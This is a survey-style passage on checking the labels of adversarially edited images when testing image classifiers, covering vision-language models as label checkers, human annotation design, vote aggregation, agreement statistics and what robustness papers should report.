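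The method also assumes that the generator isn't designed to produce exemplars that the classifier gets right for the wrong reasons. If an exemplar shows a log on a lake and the classifier labels it "canoe" because of the water, the pair still counts.

Hu and colleagues reduce another kind of label error by using broader classes. If the instruction asks for a great white shark, the answer "tiger shark" no longer counts as a successful attack. This lowered their attack's relative success rate from 62.0% to 47.9% in the same test, so part of the original rate probably came from confusions between similar classes, where a generated image is most likely to be ambiguous.

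### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so it can name the class without a special filter. The earlier CIFAR-10 check used GPT-4 this way, and GPT-4 recognised the attacked photographs much less often than people did. Newer models are better, but as of 2026 the evidence doesn't support using them alone to check labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. Measured against the new labels, OpenAI's vision-language model GPT-5.4 was right 77.6% of the time, and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, was right 91.4% of the time. On photographs that showed a single class and had an original label the annotators rejected, GPT-5.4 scored 46.1% and EVA-02 scored 35.6%.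 GPT-5.4 therefore did better than EVA-02 on the photographs where a checker is most needed, but it was still wrong on more than half of them.

The ImageNet images are ordinary photographs with 1,000 possible classes, many of them similar species or objects. A model would make fewer mistakes with only ten digits or ten kinds of object to choose from, and models newer than GPT-5.4 may also do better on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues conclude that a language model alone outperforms crowd workers who have had little training, and that people and a model together outperform either alone.

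The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 625 ImageNet photographs, each with four possible answers: the original label and three random classes. It chose the original label 99.6% of the time, even though annotators had found that 88 of the photographs didn't show that class. For those 88, the right class wasn't among the options, and the original label was usually the closest.

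A tester who offers a model "3" and a few implausible alternatives could get the same false confirmation. GPT-4o chose the annotators' label for 52% of the disputed single-class photographs when Kisel and colleagues offered it that label, the original label and two random classes, and for 39% when they offered all 1,000 classes. A useful check should therefore offer every class, including the ones most easily confused, and a "none of these" option.

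Good average agreement can also hide a large error in one part of an experiment. *DifFRACT* (2026) used Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, as an extra rater of generated images. In four of five experiments, the model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. But for one set of edits, the success rate was 87.5% based on the annotators' answers and 37.5% based on the model's. The raters were judging the effects of edits rather than class labels, but a tester who checks only average agreement could miss the same kind of gap in labels.

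### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If a tester used the classifier under test to check its own labels, it would agree with itself every time and score 100%. A separate checker causes a milder form of this problem whenever it shares the classifier's weaknesses. It can happen in two ways:

- An attacked photograph still shows a horse, but both programs answer "deer". The checker changes the label to "deer", and a real error becomes a correct answer.
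- An edited 3 now shows an 8, but both programs answer "3". The checker confirms the inherited label, and the classifier again gets credit for an error.

In both cases the shared mistake raises the score. Suppose 1,000 attacked images all keep their class and the classifier gets 300 wrong. If the checker gives the same wrong answer for 100 of those and is right about the rest, the score rises from 70% to 80%.

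Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that such overlap is realistic. They made attacked images using one version of CLIP, then had other models classify each picture as a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. The relative success rate was 97.5% against the CLIP model used for the attack, between 28% and 63% against five other versions, 22% against LLaVA-1.5 and 35% against Qwen2.5-VL. A tester might well have used either of the last two, both vision-language models, as a checker. An attack on one model clearly can carry over to others that had no part in it. The exact rates are a poor guide to current checkers, though, because the percentages fit samples of only 36 to 40 images each and both vision-language models are now old.

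A checker that agrees with people on ordinary photographs may still fail on attacked ones. A fair test would compare the checker's answers with human labels on a sample of attacked images made for the classifier in question.

Using a model from another developer may help if its errors are different. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge models' descriptions of visual puzzles, and it agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions. GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, so *VRIQ* added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge in case GPT-5.2's judgments shared the biases of its drafts. Volkov and colleagues warn of a similar problem when a benchmark tests the same models that labelled it. The score may then measure how closely a model matches the labeller's training data instead of how well it interprets images.

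### Sharing the work between software and people

A mixed scheme uses software for the clear cases and people for the rest. It could work like this:

1. Two checkers of different designs, neither of them used to make the images, name the class of each image. They choose from the full list of classes plus "none", without receiving the inherited label.
2. If both give the inherited label, the tester accepts it for now.
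3. People label all the other images, and every image that the classifier got "wrong", since bad labels gather there.
4. People also label a random sample of the accepted images, to estimate how many wrong labels remain.

In Volkov and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 and the image-text model SigLIP 2 gave the same answer for 6,801 of the 10,000 photographs in ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same classes as ImageNet. On ImageNet itself, 4.7% of their shared answers were wrong according to the new labels. If shared answers were accepted as labels, people would have to label only about a third of the photographs, but perhaps one in twenty of the accepted labels would still be wrong. The error rate could be higher on attacked images, because an attack can push both models towards the same mistake.

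The random sample shows whether that has happened. Suppose a classifier gets 2,500 of 10,000 attacked images wrong, and the checkers confirm the labels of 6,500 of the other 7,500. People label the 2,500 errors, the 1,000 unconfirmed images and a random sample of 500 confirmed ones, or 4,000 in all. If 10 of the 500 have a wrong label, about 130 of the 6,500 have one too. The classifier gave the inherited label for all of those and was counted as correct, so its score is about 1.3 points too high.

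A program can also choose which images people should label and learn from their answers, which is called active learning. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines active learning with several measures of how similar two images are. Its method separated valid from invalid images with an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier methods given the same amount of human work.

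The people in such a scheme make mistakes too. Kisel and colleagues had annotators review difficult photographs for which GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' first labels. The annotators saw the competing answers without being told where each came from, and in about half the cases they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to the existing label. A disagreement between a person and a program is therefore a good reason to check the label again, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

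## How should human labels be collected, and how far can they be trusted?

A human label depends on both the image and how researchers collect the label. The same people can assign an edited image to a different class if they have different options to choose from or less time to look, and the same responses can produce different labels depending on how researchers count them.

### The answers on offer

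*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed how much the answer options matter. The study used ten computer-made patterns that look like nonsense to most people but that a network classifies with over 99% confidence. For example, the network classifies a glowing orange curve as a volcano. Two groups of 100 people chose among four labels for each pattern, including the network's label. For one group, the other three labels came at random from a list of 48. For the other group, those three labels shared a visible feature with the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve.

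People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were similar. Guessing would give 25%. People shown random alternatives were apparently ruling out bad options rather than recognising volcanoes. Implausible alternatives can therefore lead people to confirm wrong labels, as they did with GPT-4o.

A choice between two classes, as in the study by Reznik and colleagues, also can't show when people see a third class or nothing at all. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note this limit in their own experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Participants who called a perturbed picture of a dog a cat may only have found it a poor picture of a dog.

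A "cannot tell" button solves part of this. Without one, the people in Borji's pilot would have had to guess the class of most of the heavily changed photographs, and lucky guesses would have raised their share of correct answers from 8% to about 16%.

Asking people to confirm a single label is even riskier. ImageNet's annotators were shown a class name and a grid of photographs, and picked the ones that contained that object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) repeated this question with several labels per photograph and found that annotators often accepted labels that can't all be true of one object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone shown only one breed's name has no reason to reject a similar dog. Likewise, people could say yes to "Is this a 3?" when they would have answered "8" to an open question.

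Annotators can't read through a list of 1,000 classes for every image, so Tsipras and colleagues collected about 14 possible labels per photograph, made up of the original label and predictions from ten networks. They used the yes-or-no question to remove the unlikely ones, then had new annotators choose among the rest. For edited images, the shortlist should include the source class, the target class and the tested classifier's answer, so that annotators can confirm or reject the labels in dispute.

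### Who looks, and for how long

Raters who see the source image know its original class and may still see that class in the edited version. Borji's software therefore never shows a participant the same photograph at two levels of change. Researchers who also want labels for the originals can ask different raters or collect those labels last, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

Brief viewing is useful for studying vision, but it increases errors, and a label should record what a person sees when they have time to look. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) showed that perturbations can make people pick a wrong class even when the right one is among the options. Veerabadran and colleagues also showed images briefly, to make people more sensitive to faint changes. When they removed the time limit for cats and dogs, people still made errors on 13.5%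 of the attacked images, compared with 8.9% when the same perturbation was turned upside down, which keeps its size but breaks its match with the picture.

The choice of raters can matter just as much. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) repeated a study in which people confirmed the labels of ImageNet photographs. They kept the question but screened workers more strictly and changed the mix of images in each grid. The average share of people who confirmed a label rose from 71% to 85.2%. That 14-point rise is large enough to alter many comparisons in this field.

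Screening can also remove many people. Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. In their first experiment, they invited 128 people and kept 74. Seventeen failed a colour vision test, 16 failed a comprehension test, 5 failed attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons. Reznik and colleagues excluded 4 of 64 people after checking for answers given in under a second, long runs of the same answer, mistakes on easy photographs and inconsistent answers to 30 repeated images.

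Attention checks should use images whose class isn't in doubt. If researchers exclude people for disagreeing with the label an edited image inherited from the original, they remove the answers they need. The pass mark also has to suit the images. Borji set it at 55% because attentive people got only 85% of the unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs right.

### Turning ten answers into one label

Suppose ten people label an edited 3. Five answer "8", three answer "3", one answers "5" and one chooses "none". One of the people who answered "3" is very confident. Three rules similar to those in earlier studies give three results:

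| Rule | Label | A classifier that answers "8" is |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 8 | correct |
| At least 70% agreement | no label | not scored |
| Original class stands if one confident rater gives it | 3 | wrong |

The 70% rule suits studies that aim to show that edits change the class, because it ignores doubtful cases. The confident-rater rule favours the inherited label, so it suits studies that aim to show that such labels are wrong. It is a poor choice for showing that a classifier made an error, because it counts many doubtful errors. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the answers and also publish the result under at least one other rule.

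With few raters, chance often determines whether an image near the threshold passes. A digit that 60% of people would read as an 8 should fail the 70% rule, but it passes 38% of the time with ten raters and about 13% of the time with 40. A digit that 80% of people would read as an 8 fails 12% of the time with ten raters.

Researchers make a subtler error when they use the same answers to select images and to describe them. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The kept coins look rigged, but if flipped again they would land heads only about half the time.

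Engstrom and colleagues found this selection effect in ImageNetV2. The ImageNetV2 team had used about ten answers per photograph to choose images as easy to confirm as those in ImageNet. In those original answers, people confirmed the label 73% of the time for ImageNetV2 and 71% for ImageNet. When 40 new people judged each photograph, the rates were 80.7% for ImageNetV2 and 85.2% for ImageNet. Classifiers had scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but only about 3.6 points of that drop remained unexplained after Engstrom and colleagues corrected for the selection effect. A robustness study that keeps only edits with clear votes should also collect new answers before it reports how clearly people saw the new class.

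### Three questions that sound alike

Studies of edited images ask people at least three different things: what an image shows, whether it looks altered, and whether it shows the same thing as another image. The answers can differ for one edit:

| Edit | What is it? | Does it look altered? | Same thing as the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green lizard turned bright red | lizard | yes | yes |
| A 3 neatly redrawn as an 8 | 8 | no | no |
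| A beagle replaced by another beagle | beagle | no | no |

Only the first question gives a class label. The last one suits face verification.

Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if neither showed one. People favoured the version that neural networks also scored as more cat-like, with a bias of a few percentage points, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 brightness steps. People are therefore slightly sensitive to such changes, but someone can find one picture of a truck more cat-like than another and still call both trucks, so the result doesn't show that the label changed.

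SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, is the largest study of whether edited images look altered. Each of its 346 participants rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), giving 34,600 ratings in all. The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a different group of people rated each attack. GPT-4o also rated the images.

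| Attack | Fooled the network | People's rating, real | People's rating, attacked | GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 89% |
| cAdv (recolouring) | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool (recolouring) | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 95% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 29% |
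| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 61% |

People noticed the changes made by all six attacks. Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat real and attacked images as equally convincing if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.2, but even AdvPP's average rating differed from that of real images by 1.1. They used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that a difference is small. An ordinary test may find no significant difference simply because the study had too few participants.

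People also trusted real photographs less when the attacked ones were more convincing. In the AdvPP experiment, the average rating for real images fell from about 1 to 0.59. Ratings therefore depend on the other images in a session, and a baseline should come from the same session as the edited images.

GPT-4o could serve as a first screen for four of the attacks, at a cost of about $4.90 for nearly 3,000 images. It is least useful for AdvPP, because it missed most of that attack's changes, which people also found hardest to notice. Newer models may do better.

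None of these ratings measures whether a label changed. Natural Color Fool often spreads unrealistic colours over a whole picture, but a lizard that has been turned red is still a lizard, so a classifier that calls it something else has made a real error. ACA produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, and some may no longer show the original class. SCOOTER doesn't check that the human label is unchanged, although Fazlija and colleagues' own definition requires it, so a study of label errors would also have to ask the same participants to name the object.

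### How often people are wrong without any edit

People who disagree with the label of an edited image may have misread the image. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by mixing unmodified images into the test. Misreading was very rare on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 Borji's five participants named the wrong class for about 8% of the unmodified photographs and pressed "cannot tell" for another 7%.

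Training labellers has limited benefit when there are many similar classes. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) tested people on *ImageNet-A-Plus*, a set of 3,286 natural photographs that a standard network gets wrong even after the researchers cropped away much of the background. Four adults studied 600 labelled photographs from 200 classes, but two of them then failed to reach the required 90% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

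The other two annotators labelled 600 of the hard photographs and could look back at the training examples. They got 79.5% and 76.7% right, far better than the 49.6% that the study's best network scored on the full set, but each still got more than one in five wrong. At least one of them was right about 553 photographs, or 92%, which suggests that many errors came from individual slips and gaps in knowledge, not from unrecognisable objects. More raters might correct some of these errors.

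For an edited image with a label like "Norwich terrier", researchers can either train raters and test them on unmodified images of the same classes, or ask them for a broader class such as "dog". Broader classes make the human labels more reliable, but they hide any edit that turns one breed into another.

### Mugs, cups and turnips

Some class names overlap so much that even experts couldn't separate them. *The Importance of Image Interpretation* (Zhao, Dang and Larson, 2022) proposes judging a classifier's answer by its meaning. If a picture shows a mug, "turnip" would be an error but "cup" would not.

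Google Cloud Vision is a commercial service whose full list of labels isn't public, so its labels couldn't be matched exactly with ImageNet's class names. Instead, one person compared the labels it returned for 400 photographs, before and after three attacks, with the original labels. An attack counted as successful if none of the service's top ten labels was related in meaning to the original label. The judging took about 27 hours.

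| Service | Unmodified photographs judged wrong | After the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 31.5% | 62.5% |
| Label detection | 9.75% | 35.0% |

Without the unmodified photographs as a baseline, the attack on object detection would seem to cause errors on 62.5% of images, although it raised the error rate by only 31 percentage points.

The weakness of the proposal is that relatedness depends on the purpose. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an espresso that the service labels "tableware", which is acceptable only if the cup is what matters. If a classifier mistakes a bedroom for a living room, the label is wrong, but it doesn't help someone who wants to hide that the photograph shows the inside of their home. For an app that identifies mushrooms, confusing two closely related species could be the worst error. Researchers should therefore write down which classes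 count as equivalent before they score answers, and have several people apply the list. Zhao and colleagues used only one judge, and they recommend using several and measuring how well the judges agree.

### Intervals, baselines and agreement

When Tramèr and colleagues report that 37 of 100 automated edits changed the label, the 37% is an estimate from a small sample. If p is the observed share and n the number of images, a 95% interval for the true share (the Wilson interval) is

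(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 0.37 and n = 100, this gives about 28% to 47%. At the same bound, 44 of 50 hand edits changed the label, which gives 76% to 94%. The two intervals are far apart, so the advantage of hand editing is very unlikely to be due to chance. The formula also works when no labels changed. If people see no new class in any of 20 edited images, the true rate could still be as high as 16%, so a small study can't show that an edit is safe.

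The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of images, but other raters might also have answered differently. To account for both, Reznik and colleagues repeatedly drew a random set of participants and a random set of images from their data, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result 10,000 times. Their interval is the middle 95% of those results. Neither method corrects for a badly worded question.

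To correct for ordinary misreading, let b be the share of answers that reject the label of unmodified images and d the share that reject the inherited label of edited ones. If people misread intact images equally often in both groups, and nobody gives the old class for an image that has lost it, the share of images that lost their class is

q = (d − b)/(1 − b).

In Borji's pilot, b was 15%, and d was 37% for images changed by a distance of 5. This gives q = 0.22/0.85, or about 26%, so misreading accounts for nearly a third of the apparent loss. The estimate is very rough because there were only 19 answers at that distance. The formula also doesn't show whether people saw a new class or nothing at all, so the researcher needs to check the answers themselves.

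Raw agreement between raters is hard to interpret, because people who guess also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Two of Reznik and colleagues' participants agreed 81.3% of the time with two options. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so kappa is roughly 0.63. With ten equally common options, the same 81.3% would give a kappa of 0.79.

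The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Li and colleagues report how often their two annotators were right:

| | Second annotator right | Second annotator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator right | 384 | 93 |
| First annotator wrong | 76 | 47 |

The two annotators were both right or both wrong on 431 of 600 photographs, or 71.8%. Two people with their accuracies would reach 65.7% by chance, so kappa is only 0.18. When one annotator got a photograph wrong, the other often got it right. They still chose the same class on at least the 384 photographs they both got right. With 200 classes, almost none of that agreement is due to chance, so kappa for the labels themselves is at least about 0.64. A paper that reports a kappa should state whether it measures agreement on correctness or on labels.

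Counting the people who did better than chance can also exaggerate how much people agree with a network. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) reports that 88% of participants chose the network's label for nonsense patterns at above-chance rates, with 48 labels to choose from. Dujmović and colleagues point out that participants needed to match the network on only 2 of 48 images to be counted, and that 45% of blindfolded people would have met this criterion. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, which is well above the 2% expected from guessing but still means disagreeing with it on about 90%.

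### When disagreement is worth keeping

A majority vote is a good way to correct occasional labeling mistakes. If 39 of 40 people read a digit as an 8 and one reads it as a 3, the label is 8. But if half of them see an 8 and half see a 3, the image is ambiguous, and choosing one label discards that important fact. Edits that gradually change an image from one class to another are bound to produce such cases.

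Repeated images and confidence ratings help distinguish uncertainty from confident disagreement. People who change their answers when an image is repeated, or who say they are guessing, are unsure what they see. People who answer confidently and consistently but disagree with each other probably see different things or understand the class names differently. In Reznik and colleagues' data, other people's majority choice predicted a participant's answer about 93% of the time when the participant was certain, compared with about 86% overall.

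For ambiguous images, researchers can record the share of raters who gave each answer. The invented digit above would have the label "50% 8, 30% 3, 10% 5, 10% none". A classifier would score 0.5 for answering "8" and 0.3 for answering "3". No answer can score above 0.5 on this image, so researchers should compare a classifier's total with the highest total possible with one answer per image. They can also compare the classifier with a person by checking how well the majority of the other raters predicts each rater's answer. This majority must exclude the rater's own vote. When Reznik and colleagues included it, the prediction rate rose from 85.9% to 88.1% because each rater's vote always matches their own answer.

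Shares shouldn't be used if an image has several correct labels. Both labels are right for a photograph with a terrier and a football, so the photograph isn't ambiguous. Tsipras and colleagues found that more than a fifth of 10,000 ImageNet photographs contained objects from at least two classes, and that for 650 of them most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the official label. Classifiers scored about 10 points lower on photographs with several objects, but this gap almost disappeared when the label of any object present counted as correct. If an edit adds an object, testers should accept both classes or ask specifically about the main object.

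### What a robustness paper should report

Most of this takes only a paragraph and a table, and readers can't judge a human label without it:

- the exact question, all the answer options, the viewing time, and whether raters saw the source image or its label
- how the researchers recruited, trained, paid and screened the raters, and how many people they excluded and why
- how they chose the images, in particular whether people saw only the classifier's apparent errors
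- the number of answers per image, the rule for combining them, and the results under a second rule
- the shares of edited images that kept their class, changed to another class or had no class, with intervals
- the same figures for unmodified images from the same session and, if possible, for images with a random change of equal size
- agreement between raters, corrected for chance
- the classifier's score with inherited labels and with human labels, on the same images
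- every individual answer, in a public file, so that others can apply a different rule

Human labels are fairly inexpensive to collect. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study with 50 participants, who give 5,000 ratings in total, costs about £215. That would cover 500 images at ten answers each, though naming an object from a long list takes more time than rating how real it looks.
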